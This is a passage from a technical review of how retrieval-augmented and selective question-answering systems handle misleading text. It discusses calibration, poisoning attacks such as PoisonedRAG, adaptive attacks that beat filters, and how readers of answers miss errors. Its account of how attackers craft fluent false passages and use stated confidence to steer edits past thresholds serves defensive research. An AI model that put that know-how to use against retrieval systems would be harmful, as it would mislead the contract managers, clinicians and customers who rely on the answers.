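which rises with $d$, so a threshold on MaxProb does just as well. This is a demanding condition. A model can be calibrated on average over a benchmark and still give 95% to the distributor's deadline. Heng and Soh note that modern classifiers often fail the condition, and they propose scores that compare an input with training examples the model got right and wrong. They tested these on image and text classification, not on question answering.

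### Unfamiliar and adversarial questions

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) measured how well MaxProb works when some questions differ from the training data. They trained a BERT model on SQuAD and tested it on 4,000 SQuAD questions mixed with 4,000 from one of five other collections, such as questions about news articles. The model got 81% of the SQuAD questions right and between 18% and 48% of the others. Its confidence was lower on the unfamiliar questions, but still too high. When MaxProb was 0.6, about 80% of its answers to SQuAD questions were right, compared with about 45% of its answers to unfamiliar ones, so a single threshold can't suit both groups.

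Kamath and colleagues therefore trained a small separate model, a calibrator, to predict whether the main model's answer was right. Its seven inputs were the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest probabilities. It was trained on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from an unfamiliar collection other than the one used in the test, since a developer can foresee only some of what users will ask. The table gives average coverage over all 20 pairings of collections.

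| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on both | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of the same answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The calibrator helped, but at 90% accuracy it left 70% of questions unanswered. The true error rate was probably somewhat below 10%, because the test scored answers by exact match. In one pairing, 62% of a sample of confident errors were acceptable alternatives or slightly different spans. The calibrator was also poor at recognising unanswerable questions, so it can't replace a no-answer option. Its exact match on SQuAD 2.0 was 54.0%, compared with 48.9% for always giving the more common response.

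The unfamiliar questions in that study were not written to mislead, but *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (Varshney, Mishra and Baral, 2022) also included adversarial data. It compared MaxProb with several alternatives on 17 datasets. For question answering, the area under MaxProb's risk-coverage curve was 6.71% on ordinary questions, 46.73% on unfamiliar ones and 33.69% on adversarial ones. Average risk was therefore five times as high on adversarial questions as on ordinary ones. Some of that increase would occur with any confidence score, because a model that makes more errors has a higher curve however well it ranks its answers.

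The best alternative, which runs the model many times with random parts switched off and averages the results, reduced the adversarial figure only to 33.05. Varshney and colleagues conclude that every alternative did worse than MaxProb in the adversarial setting. In their own question answering figures, however, four of the five alternatives beat MaxProb by less than a point. The paper doesn't name an adversarial dataset for question answering, so it is hard to know what kind of misleading text these numbers reflect.

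### Language models that read retrieved documents

Both studies used BERT. With a current language model, a developer can ask for a confidence percentage along with the answer, or ask the same question several times and count how often the replies agree. Many commercial models don't expose their internal probabilities, so these may be the only confidence measures a customer has.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, tested agreement across 16 replies as a measure of confidence, mainly in open models with about 7 billion parameters. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. On an English test set, the score was 0.127 without documents, 0.192 with ten unhelpful documents chosen for their resemblance to the question, and 0.026 when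 one of the ten supported the answer. A model that always reported full confidence and was right 97% of the time would score 0.03, so the 0.026 may mostly show that the questions were easy once the answer was in the text.

When given ten unhelpful documents, the models were strongly overconfident in the answers they gave, and they also refused many questions that they could have answered correctly with no documents. So when the search step fails, neither a confident answer nor a refusal is a good guide to whether the model could have answered correctly.

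Unhelpful documents are still a milder test than false ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, asked four small open models to state their confidence as a percentage, and measured its expected calibration error. This measure sorts $N$ answers into ten bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

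With ordinary search results from Wikipedia, the models' average calibration errors across four question sets ranged from 0.41 to 0.58. A model that assigned 90% confidence to every answer and was right half the time would have an error of 0.4.

Liu and colleagues also measured how well stated confidence ranks answers, using the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one. The averages ranged from 0.55 to 0.68, compared with 0.5 for random scores. With a ranking this weak, no confidence threshold can reliably separate right answers from wrong ones.

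In a controlled test, two of the models received the correct passage either alone or with two false ones that supported a different answer. The false passages raised calibration error by 31.6% in one model and 35.1% in the other, and worsened the ranking, while average stated confidence barely changed. When the extra passages were merely irrelevant, stated confidence went up.

Liu and colleagues reduced the calibration error by training the models on about 2,000 examples in which the model assesses each passage before answering. Under one of their rules, the model answers from its own stored knowledge when passages contradict each other. That may suit general-knowledge questions, but no model has memorised the supply contract, and in a hospital the rule could override the local guideline. In both cases it would be safer for the model to abstain and show the reader the conflicting passages.

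A model's stored knowledge can still serve as a warning signal. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), Qwen2.5-14B answered 91.5% of the questions in one set correctly without documents and 42.0% with misleading ones, although the prompt told it to be sceptical of the text. If a program asked each question with and without documents, many of those answers would change. But answers would also change whenever a good document corrected an outdated fact, and for a private contract the answer without documents would only be a guess.

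### Stated confidence under attack

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, made small adversarial changes to the wording of multiple-choice questions to try to lower the model's stated confidence. In one test on medical exam questions, GPT-3.5's average confidence fell only from 93.7% to 92.3%, but 31.7% of its right answers changed. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, average confidence fell from 94.1% to 93.4% and 21.6% of the right answers changed. Confidence fell on only 9% of the TruthfulQA questions, so most of the changed answers showed no drop in confidence.

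How much confidence fell under attack depended on the prompt. When the prompt required a confidence score for each reasoning step as well as for the answer, GPT-3.5's average confidence on TruthfulQA fell from 68.8% to 58.7% under the same attack. This drop was more visible, but 28.1% of the right answers still changed.

These models are old, and some changes of answer may have been reasonable because the edits included deleting words, which can change a question's meaning. The attack's aim was also the opposite of what someone would want if they were trying to get a wrong answer past a threshold. They would look for edits that keep the confidence high, and these results suggest that such edits are common.

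### A separate model as the judge

If a model's own confidence scores are unreliable, a second model could provide them. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) tests this approach with six language models, including GPT-5.2. The language model splits a question into conditions, and a much smaller model scores how strongly the evidence supports or contradicts each one. On PubMedQA, a set of yes, no or maybe questions about medical abstracts, between 46% and 66% of the answers were wrong when the system answered 80% of the questions.

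On PubMedQA, all six models tested by Abdaljalil and colleagues had slightly higher error rates when they declined the least confident fifth of the questions than when they answered everything. The increase was 0.6 to 4.5 points, calculated from the published accuracies and the risks at 80% coverage. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims to verify, the same step lowered the error rate by about 10 points. The paper reports that abstention often halves the risk, but its PubMedQA results at high coverage do not support this.

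Part of the problem may be how the system computes confidence. For each condition, it subtracts the strongest contradiction score from the strongest support score. Its confidence is the largest absolute difference among the conditions that matter. Suppose a question about whether a drug reduces deaths in adults splits into "the study tested adults" and "deaths fell". The abstract clearly supports the first, scoring 0.95 for support and 0.02 for contradiction, a difference of 0.93. One sentence supports the second at 0.9 and a misleading one contradicts it at 0.9, a difference of zero. If 0.9 is enough to count as a contradiction, the system answers "no" with a confidence of 0.93, which comes entirely from the undisputed first condition.

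### Setting a limit on selective risk

Some methods choose the threshold to keep selective risk below a stated limit. They need a calibration set, which contains questions with known answers that were not used in training. In *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, Lin and Dong (2026) compared several methods at a limit of 15%, using two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The questions came from CoQA, which consists of conversations about a passage, and MedMCQA, which consists of multiple-choice medical questions.

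The obvious method picks the lowest confidence threshold at which no more than 15% of the accepted answers in the calibration set are wrong. On new questions from the same set, its error rate exceeded 15% in 61% to 72% of random trials, because it tends to pick a threshold at which the calibration error rate was low by chance. A more cautious method uses a 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate instead of the observed rate. Its error rate exceeded 15% in 1% to 3% of trials, but it answered only 35% to 55% of the questions.

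Lin and Dong propose an intermediate rule. With a limit $\alpha$ of 0.15, every wrong answer the system gives adds $1 - \alpha = 0.85$ to a total, and every right one subtracts 0.15. The total is zero or less exactly when at most 15% of the answers are wrong. The rule goes through the calibration questions from most to least confident and requires the total, plus a safety margin, to stay at or below zero at each step, so a lucky run of right answers further down isn't enough to qualify. They report coverage of 43% to 62%, with the error rate exceeding the limit in 7% to 14% of trials.

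As printed, however, the rule will usually reject every question. After the most confident answer, the total is at best −0.15, while the safety margin on the same scale is about 0.85. The requirement therefore fails at the first step and at every lower threshold. The rule avoids this only if at least six right answers tie for the highest confidence. The experiments presumably used a variant of the rule, and their results need an independent check.

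The guarantee is also weaker than a customer might expect. Selective risk will not exceed $\alpha$ on average over possible calibration sets and future questions, as the calibration set grows without limit. Lin and Dong state that this does not guarantee anything for the particular, finite calibration set that a hospital has collected. With 100 calibration questions, the system's error rate on CoQA exceeded the limit in 26% of trials, and with 1,500 it did so in 12%. Under a stricter limit of 5%, the system answered only 10% to 12% of the questions, and in 16% to 22% of trials no threshold met the requirement.

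Any such limit also depends on the test's definition of a wrong answer. For CoQA, Lin and Dong count an answer as correct if its F1 is at least 0.5. Under a guarantee with that threshold, "within 90 days" would count as a correct answer to the contracts manager's question.

### Why the future must resemble the calibration set

Lin and Dong's proof assumes that the calibration questions and future questions are independent draws from the same distribution. The threshold is chosen because it worked on the calibration questions, and the method doesn't check whether new questions are similar to them.

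A short calculation shows how quickly the limit can fail. Let coverage be $\phi$ and selective risk $R$ on questions like those in the calibration set. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of future questions meets misleading text, and that in the worst case the system answers all of these wrongly with high confidence. Then

$$R_{\text{new}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\phi R + \varepsilon}{(1-\varepsilon)\,\phi + \varepsilon}$$

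With the earlier figures of 80% coverage and 2% risk, misleading text in 5% of questions raises the risk to 8%. To keep the risk below 5%, misleading text must affect fewer than about 2.5% of questions. A larger calibration set doesn't help, because it only improves the estimate of $R$, which describes questions without misleading text.

Ordinary changes, such as a supplier's new contract template, also break the assumption. But a new template has no tendency to produce errors that pass the threshold, whereas an attacker can keep revising a text until it does. One planted document can also mislead everyone who asks about its subject, so the resulting errors aren't independent. If a developer adds known attacks to the calibration set, the limit covers those attacks at the frequency they have in that set, but an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts to it, will use a different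 attack.

Even if the overall mix of questions stays the same, a low average error rate can hide a dangerous cluster of errors. If 32 of the 800 answered questions concern drug allergies and all 16 errors fall among them, selective risk is still 2%, but half the answers about allergies are wrong. Someone who wants to mislead a system about one drug or one clause needs only a few such errors, which would barely change the overall figure.

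Showing users the confidence score can also help attackers. According to *Confidence Elicitation* (2025), an attacker can watch the stated confidence fall as the wording changes and so find the edits that eventually change the answer. A shop's public chatbot can hide the score and still use it to decide when to pass a customer to a person.

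## Do filters and robust training stop adversarial text?

A confidence threshold acts only after misleading text has affected the answer. Developers can act earlier by training the model to resist such text, removing the text before the model reads it, or limiting how far any single document can change the answer.

### Training on distractors

If added sentences mislead a system, an obvious remedy is to train it on paragraphs that contain such sentences, with the correct answer still marked. Jia and Liang tried this with a single BiDAF model. Paying people to correct a distractor for every training question would have cost too much, so they used the program's raw sentences. They added one to each training paragraph and trained the model from scratch on these paragraphs and the originals. The table shows its F1 scores.

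| Test questions | Ordinary training | Training with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Original SQuAD | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSent, altered | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The retraining almost cancelled the effect of AddSent and lowered the score on ordinary questions by less than a point. Jia and Liang then changed the attack by putting the distractor at the start of the paragraph instead of the end and using different fake answers, such as Charles Babbage where the training sentences had Jeff Dean. The gain from retraining shrank from 35.6 points to 4.9. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the names it had seen in training. Ignoring the last sentence would cause new errors in contracts, where the last sentence of a clause often holds the exception.

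*Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, 2026) reports much greater success with ELECTRA-base, a span model with 110 million parameters. Its exact match score rose from 68.9% to 89.9% on AddSent and from 85.5% to 90.7% on ordinary SQuAD questions. Further training on a mixture of roughly 80% ordinary and 20% AddSent examples produced 19.5 of the 21 points gained on AddSent.

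The remaining 1.5 points came from a method aimed directly at distractors. A program finds up to five other names, dates or numbers in the passage that have the same type as the correct answer. If $S_c$ is the score of the correct span and $S_1, \dots, S_n$ are the scores of its rivals, training reduces

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{S_c}}{e^{S_c} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{S_i}}$$

In the supply contract, "45 days" would be a rival to "within 30 days". With the earlier scores of 9.8 and 9.7, $L$ is 0.74. $L$ falls to 0.05 when the correct span leads by 3 points.

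Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh's results are probably inflated, because their training examples seem to come from the test set. AddSent's 1,000 questions come from SQuAD's development set, with up to five distractors each. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh break down their model's results over 3,560 examples. They train on 1,779, almost exactly half, and describe no held-out portion. Even if they tested only on the other half, a random split would put versions of the same question in both halves, and the model could score well by remembering the answer. If a question has four versions and one is in the test half, the chance that at least one of the other three is in the training half is seven in eight.

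The score on ordinary questions may have the same problem. The study trains on 10,570 ordinary examples, the same number as in the SQuAD development set it uses for testing. Training on the test questions would help explain why accuracy on ordinary questions rose by five points, when Jia and Liang's retraining had slightly lowered it. But similar training lowered the exact match score of ELECTRA-small, a model with 14 million parameters, from 78.2% to 62.9% on ordinary questions, which would be strange if it had been trained on them.

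Some of the gain may also come from learning where answers should begin and end, rather than from resisting distractors. Before the extra training, only 20.7% of ELECTRA-small's errors on AddSent were spans from a distractor, while 30.6% partly matched the reference answer. A model that learns where SQuAD's annotators usually begin and end an answer will correct many of those partial matches.

The study shows that a model of this size can learn to handle AddSent's distractors without becoming worse at ordinary questions. It doesn't show how well the model would handle distractors from another source, and Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh acknowledge that they tested no other adversarial set. Buyers of a system trained this way should ask for results on documents absent from training, with distractors written by a different method.

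### Filtering by fluency and similarity

A filter leaves the model unchanged and tries to remove adversarial text from its input. Many filters score fluency. A language model assigns each word $r_i$ of a text $R$ a probability given the words before it, and the filter averages the negative logarithms over the $n$ words:

$$f(R) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(r_i \mid r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

This score is usually called perplexity, although strictly perplexity is $e^{f(R)}$. A word with a probability of 0.2 adds 1.6 to the sum and one with a probability of 0.0001 adds 9.2, so a string of unconnected words gets a high score. The method depends on adversarial text reading badly. The gibberish that AddAny produces does read badly, but "The distributor has 45 days to cancel after a price increase" is as fluent as the clauses around it.

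Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, compared fluency filters with their own method, RAGuard. RAGuard fetches 15 passages instead of the usual five, scores the two halves of each separately, and removes a passage if the scores differ too much or either is too high. It also removes passages that resemble the question too closely, since an attacker needs that resemblance to get a text fetched. The table gives results on Natural Questions for the PoisonedRAG attack, with five false texts for each of 100 target questions. TrustRAG, an earlier filter by another team, groups the retrieved passages by similarity and then uses a language model to assess them.

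| Filter | Adversarial texts missed | Clean texts removed, under attack | Clean texts removed, no attack | Questions answered correctly, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency of the whole text | 40.7% | 69.7% | 19.7% | 65.9% |
| Fluency in short stretches | 29.2% | 20.4% | 13.6% | 80.7% |
| TrustRAG | 5.9% | 55.2% | 20.5% | 56.2% |
| RAGuard | 3.8% | 2.8% | 4.3% | 99.9% |

Across five collections and four attacks, RAGuard missed between 0.1% and 8.5% of the adversarial texts and removed between 1.9% and 9.9% of the clean ones. The miss rate alone is a poor measure of a filter. TrustRAG, for example, caught nearly all the adversarial texts but removed so many clean texts that only 74.2% of the answers were right even without an attack.

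RAGuard's published description must leave something out. It says that Cheng and colleagues used 1,000 randomly chosen passages to set the limit on how closely a passage may resemble the question. But the search step has already selected the 15 most similar passages out of millions, so the filter would remove nearly all of them. The researchers presumably set the limit some other way in their experiments. Any such limit could also remove a shop's legitimate help pages, which often repeat customers' questions word for word as headings.

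### Outliers and learned detectors

Outlier detection measures what is normal for clean documents and flags whatever deviates, so it doesn't need a description of adversarial text. *Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems* (Levi, 2026) tested this approach on about 100 questions. For each question, a language model summarised up to ten different sets of five clean passages. Levi recorded the model's internal activations, a measure of its uncertainty, and a numerical representation of the summary's meaning. Levi then replaced one to three of the five passages with false ones and checked whether any of the three measurements fell outside the normal range.

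The method missed 486 of 2,496 altered sets, or 19.5%. It didn't need to know which question the attacker was targeting, so an operator could use it to screen documents before anyone asks about them. But Levi didn't measure false alarms, and the detection rate means little without them, since a filter could catch every altered set by flagging everything. The method may well raise a fair number of false alarms, because two of its measurements define "normal" as close to the average of the clean summaries. Those summaries helped determine the average, so they lie closer to it than a new clean summary would.

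Learned detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples of clean and adversarial text. Some, such as RevPRAG, use the model's internal activations instead of the words. Levi points out that this approach needs many labelled examples and usually recognises only attacks similar to those in its training data. Jia and Liang's retrained model had the same weakness.

Filters that do well in fixed tests can fail against an attacker who adapts to them. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested a three-stage defence they had built. It reduced the success rate of a fixed attack from 79% to 1%, but an attack adapted to it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% against no defence. Cheng and colleagues also tested RAGuard against two attacks designed to evade it, and it still caught at least 92% of the texts. But in one attack the disguised texts were easier to catch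 than the originals, so this was probably not a hard test.

### A million passages and a hundred bad ones

Even a filter with good error rates can be impractical when adversarial text is rare. Suppose a collection has a million passages, of which 100 are adversarial, and a filter detects 90% of adversarial passages and raises a false alarm on 1% of clean ones. It catches 90 and misses 10. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 clean passages, or about 10,000. The share of alarms that are genuine is

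$$\frac{90}{90 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%$$

so a reviewer would find one adversarial passage in about every 112 alarms. At two minutes per alarm, the review would take some 336 hours, and a reviewer who has dismissed a hundred false alarms in a row may well dismiss the next genuine one. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, roughly a hundredth of the assumed rate and far below anything in the table above.

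If the system removes flagged passages automatically, nobody has to review them, but the collection loses about 10,000 sound passages. In a collection used on a hospital ward, one of those might be the warning about amoxicillin.

RAGuard avoids the review by checking only the passages fetched for each question. At a false alarm rate of 4.3% and 15 passages per question, it would remove at least one clean passage in about 48% of questions, if the false alarms are independent. Cheng and colleagues found that the removed text was mostly irrelevant or low-quality, and on Natural Questions other passages often contain the same fact. In the supply contract, however, only one clause gives the cancellation period. If the filter removed it, the system would answer from the next best clause, and the manager could not tell from the reply that a clause was missing.

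### Why detection is about as hard as answering

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting an adversarial input is nearly as hard as answering it correctly, if computing time doesn't matter. His examples are images, but the theorem holds for any way of measuring the distance between two inputs.

A detector in Tramèr's sense either answers or rejects each input. It is robust up to distance $\varepsilon$ on a given input if it answers the original correctly and, for every altered version within $\varepsilon$, either answers correctly or rejects. Tramèr shows how to turn such a detector into a system that never rejects and still answers correctly up to distance $\varepsilon/2$, on at least as large a share of inputs. When the detector rejects an input, the new system searches within $\varepsilon/2$ of it for one that the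 detector accepts, and gives the detector's answer for that one. Conversely, a system that answers correctly up to $\varepsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector that is robust up to $\varepsilon$, though possibly with more errors on unaltered inputs.

For example, let the distance be the number of whole sentences added or deleted, and suppose a detector is robust to any two such changes in the supply contract. An attacker adds one sentence. If the detector accepts the text, its answer is correct, because the text is only one change from the original. If it rejects the text, a program runs the detector on every version with one sentence deleted. One of these versions is the original contract, which the detector accepts and answers correctly. Any other version it accepts is at most two changes from the original, so that answer is also correct.

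Anyone who claims to have a detector that withstands two changed sentences is therefore also claiming to have a question answering system that withstands one added sentence. With images, the search takes too long to be practical, so Tramèr uses the theorem to check whether published claims are plausible. For 12 of the 14 image detectors he examined, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. Later tests completely broke many of these detectors.

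The theorem also applies to confidence thresholds, because abstaining counts as rejecting. It is less informative about wholly false documents, because they may be far from the text with the correct answer. The theorem's standard is robustness to every possible change within the distance, and a filter that falls short of this can still stop careless attackers.

### Answering from each document separately

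Some designs have a proven limit on the damage that a given number of false passages can do, but the accuracy they guarantee can be very low. Cheng and colleagues give a formula for RAGuard's minimum accuracy, but with the five passages they pass to the model, it never guarantees more than about 3% correct answers.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, a method with a much stronger guarantee. The language model answers the question from each passage separately, or replies "I don't know", so a false passage can corrupt only one answer. A program then combines the answers.

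With multiple-choice questions, the program simply counts votes. Suppose the system uses ten passages and an attacker can insert $k'$ of them, each of which displaces a genuine one. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the votes for the leading answer and the runner-up among the genuine passages that remain. The attacker can add at most $k'$ votes to the runner-up, so the result can't change if

$$v_1 - v_2 > k'$$

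Suppose a customer of the shop must choose between refund periods, and the attacker controls one passage. Of the nine genuine passages, six support 60 days, one supports 30 and two don't address the question. That gives 60 days a five-vote lead, so the answer stays the same whatever the false passage contains, even if the attacker knows exactly how the system works.

Free-text answers rarely match word for word, so RobustRAG counts keywords instead. Each answer adds at most one to any keyword's count. RobustRAG keeps the keywords that appear in enough answers, and the model writes a final reply from them without seeing the passages again. To check whether a correct reply is guaranteed, a second program works out which keywords an attacker could raise to the required count. It generates the reply for every combination of those keywords and checks that all the replies contain the correct answer.

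The table shows some of the results for ten passages, one of which the attacker controls. RealtimeQA is a set of questions about recent news. Each row covers 100 questions.

| Questions and model | Accuracy, no defence, no attack | Accuracy, RobustRAG, no attack | Guaranteed accuracy, one false passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice, Llama-2-7B | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers, Mistral-7B | 69% | 71% | 38% |
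| RealtimeQA, short answers, Llama-2-7B | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Natural Questions, short answers, Llama-2-7B | 57% | 56% | 31% |

Separate reading reduces accuracy only slightly here. The largest loss on short answers was 7 points, in a variant that combines the model's word probabilities instead of keywords. On a longer task, writing short biographies, Mistral-7B's quality scores fell by 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the variant, when the developers tuned for quality. In the timing tests, answering took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long.

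A guaranteed accuracy of 38% means that nothing is proved about the other 62% of answers, which may still be correct. When Xiang and colleagues ran the PoisonedRAG attack on the Mistral-7B system in the second row, its accuracy was 16% without the defence and 72% with it.

The guarantee weakens as the attacker controls more passages and disappears when five of the ten are false. Xiang and colleagues explain that useful genuine passages must outnumber false ones, since otherwise even a person couldn't tell from the passages which answer is right. When Cheng and colleagues tested RobustRAG with five false texts in the collection for each question, it answered 53% to 63% of questions correctly, while an undefended system answered none correctly.

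Later methods combine the evidence in different ways. *PRA-RAG* (2026) samples several groups of three passages from the eight retrieved and merges their numerical representations into one. In its standard test, one of the eight passages is false (20%, rounded down). *RAGSentinel* (2026), another method with a certificate, uses RobustRAG as one of its baselines.

A method that limits the influence of any one passage also limits the influence of the only correct passage. If ten of the shop's pages give the 60-day period and only one adds "except items bought in a sale", then with Xiang and colleagues' settings the program discards any keyword that appears in only one answer, including "sale". A hospital that has updated one guideline but left nine old copies in the collection would consistently get the old advice. The supply contract has only one clause on cancellation, so a single false passage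 would produce a tie.

The certificate also applies to a set of test questions, not to individual answers given to users. Computing it requires the clean passages and the correct answer, and an operator has neither when a user asks a real question.

### Controlling who can add documents

RobustRAG's guarantee holds only if the attacker controls few of the passages, and Xiang and colleagues recommend reducing the number of false passages before the model reads anything. The most direct way is to restrict who can add documents. Many systems don't restrict this. Levi gives the example of an email assistant, where anyone can add a document to the collection by sending a message.

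A hospital can limit its collection to guidelines that a named person has approved, and a shop can answer refund questions only from pages its own staff maintain. Neither has to delete its other documents. The shop, for example, can keep customer reviews searchable but exclude them when a question is about its terms. Approval should cover edits as well as new documents. Removing a guideline when its replacement arrives also solves the problem of the nine old copies.

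Source control also makes filters more useful. Suppose outsiders supplied 10,000 of the million passages in the earlier example, including all 100 adversarial ones. If the operator runs the same filter only on the outside material, it still catches 90 of them, but false alarms fall from about 10,000 to 99. Nearly half the alarms are now genuine, and a reviewer can check them all in a little over six hours. The filter still misses 10 adversarial passages, and the calculation fails if an attacker gains access to a staff account.

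The approach works worst for contracts. The shop decides what its own help pages contain, but the supplier may have drafted the supply contract, including the schedule that gives distributors 45 days. The 45-day term is genuine and appears in the right document, so the company can't exclude it and a filter shouldn't remove it.

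## Do human checkers catch the errors?

When a sentence like the distributor's 45-day term gets past every filter, the last safeguard is the person who reads the answer before acting on it. That person usually sees a short answer, a highlighted line from the source and a link.

### What a check involves

To check an answer from the supply contract properly, the manager has to open the contract and confirm that it is the version in force. The manager then has to read the whole sentence around the span to see whom it applies to, and then the rest of the clause, along with its heading and any definitions it relies on. The manager also has to search the other clauses for an exception or a passage that answers the question better.

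Searching the rest of the contract takes the longest, and nothing on the screen prompts the manager to do it. Suppose the manager asks how long the customer has to cancel after a price increase. The system answers "45 days" and displays the line "... has 45 days to cancel after a price increase", with the start of the sentence cut off. Every visible word fits the question, and following the link to the contract confirms only that the quotation is accurate. The full sentence begins "The distributor", but even reading that may not help if the manager's company resells the supplier's goods and the manager assumes the word refers to the company. The contract's definitions would show who the distributor is, and another clause gives the correct 30-day limit, but the manager has to look for both.

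The distributor's sentence misleads the system because it resembles the question, and that resemblance also makes it look like good evidence to a person. The shop's refund rule is easier to check, since anyone who reads to the end of the sentence finds the exception for sale items.

### Untrained readers and quoted evidence

*Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) tested whether evidence helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. A model answered real Google queries by extracting text from Wikipedia passages of about 100 words, and the researchers picked questions so that half the answers were wrong. They hired 525 online workers to accept or reject 40 answers each. Workers earned 15 cents for each right answer they accepted and lost 15 cents for each wrong one.

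Some workers heard the answers from a synthetic voice and others read them on a screen. Those given a sentence, passage or summary also got the article's title and the model's confidence score. The table shows the share of correct decisions, which would be 50% with guessing.

| Supplied with the answer | Spoken | On screen |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.2% | not tested |
| Confidence score | 68.1% | not tested |
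| Summary written by a person | 71.3% | not tested |
| Sentence containing the answer | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| Whole passage | 70.4% | 77.6% |

Evidence clearly helped, but workers with the whole passage on screen still accepted 30% of the wrong answers, compared with 40% for those who heard only a confidence score. Every form of evidence made workers more willing to accept right answers, but only some made them better at rejecting wrong ones. Workers were also poor judges of how much the responses helped them, as half of those who heard only the answer said it had helped them decide.

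The spoken results matter for customer service, where a voice assistant or call-centre agent may read the help page aloud. In speech, one sentence worked better than a passage, probably because listeners can't go back over what they've heard. But a single sentence is more likely to leave out an exception stated elsewhere on the page.

González and colleagues also looked at what had misled people. In 60% to 65% of the errors, the evidence was plausible but did not answer the question. Another 30% to 35% came from words shared by the question and the evidence. One question asked how many teams play in baseball's National League, and the system answered 30. The quoted sentence gave 30 as the total for the National and American Leagues together, "with 15 teams in each league". Many workers accepted 30 even though the sentence contained the right answer, for much the same reason that the model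 had chosen it. A reviewer may therefore miss the errors that a word-matching system is most likely to make.

A test in *QED* (2020) comes closer to the manager's situation, because every reader saw the passage with the answer highlighted. The 354 readers knew the system was wrong about half the time, yet they marked about 71% of its answers as right. Those who saw only the answer highlighted caught about 45% of the wrong answers, a figure calculated from the published averages. Highlighting the surrounding sentence raised this to 47%.

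A third group also saw marks linking each thing named in the question to the words that supposedly referred to it in the passage. In the contract, such a mark would show that the system had treated "the customer" and "the distributor" as the same party. This group caught 50% of the errors. The researchers made the marks by hand, so a working system might do less well. They also made the task hard on purpose by choosing wrong answers that the model was confident enough to give and right answers that it withheld.

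### Doctors and cited sources

Professionals are also subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from Pakistan in mid-2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers had put deliberate errors into the advice given to half the physicians on three of the cases.

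Across six cases, physicians given sound advice got the leading diagnosis right 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for those whose advice was altered in three of the cases. If the whole loss came from those three cases, accuracy on them was about 29 points lower. Physicians could choose whether to use the advice, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did.

That advice came without sources to check. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied 46 physicians using CORA, a retrieval-augmented assistant for skin diseases that cites its sources. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions unaided, then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages. They marked whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

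Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. In 48 decisions, the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong. Physicians who thought that no citation supported CORA's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 of these decisions, while those who thought that at least one did kept theirs in only 8 of 23.

Paying attention to the citations was reasonable, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supporting citation and on 65.8% of the others. But a passage can concern the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, and physicians did not reliably notice the difference. A quotation that looks relevant can therefore do more harm than no quotation, by leading a doctor to drop a correct judgement.

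The 8 in 23 figure is rough because it rests on very few decisions. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the cases with persuasive citations may have been harder. The physicians couldn't make a full check because they saw excerpts with certain sentences highlighted and no names of guidelines or textbooks, and the researchers asked them not to consult anything else.

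Better explanations may not be enough to help checkers catch errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. People also defer more to an AI output the harder it is to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. In legal work, for example, it is hard to verify an answer about a long contract whose definitions are in a schedule.

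### Court filings

Comparable experiments on lawyers are scarce. The legal studies surveyed in *From Process to Evidence* (2026) cover invented content in general chatbots, errors in commercial research tools, law professors' preferences between AI and human answers, and AI models that verify citations. None measures the share of errors that a practising lawyer catches, though court records show what happens when nobody checks.

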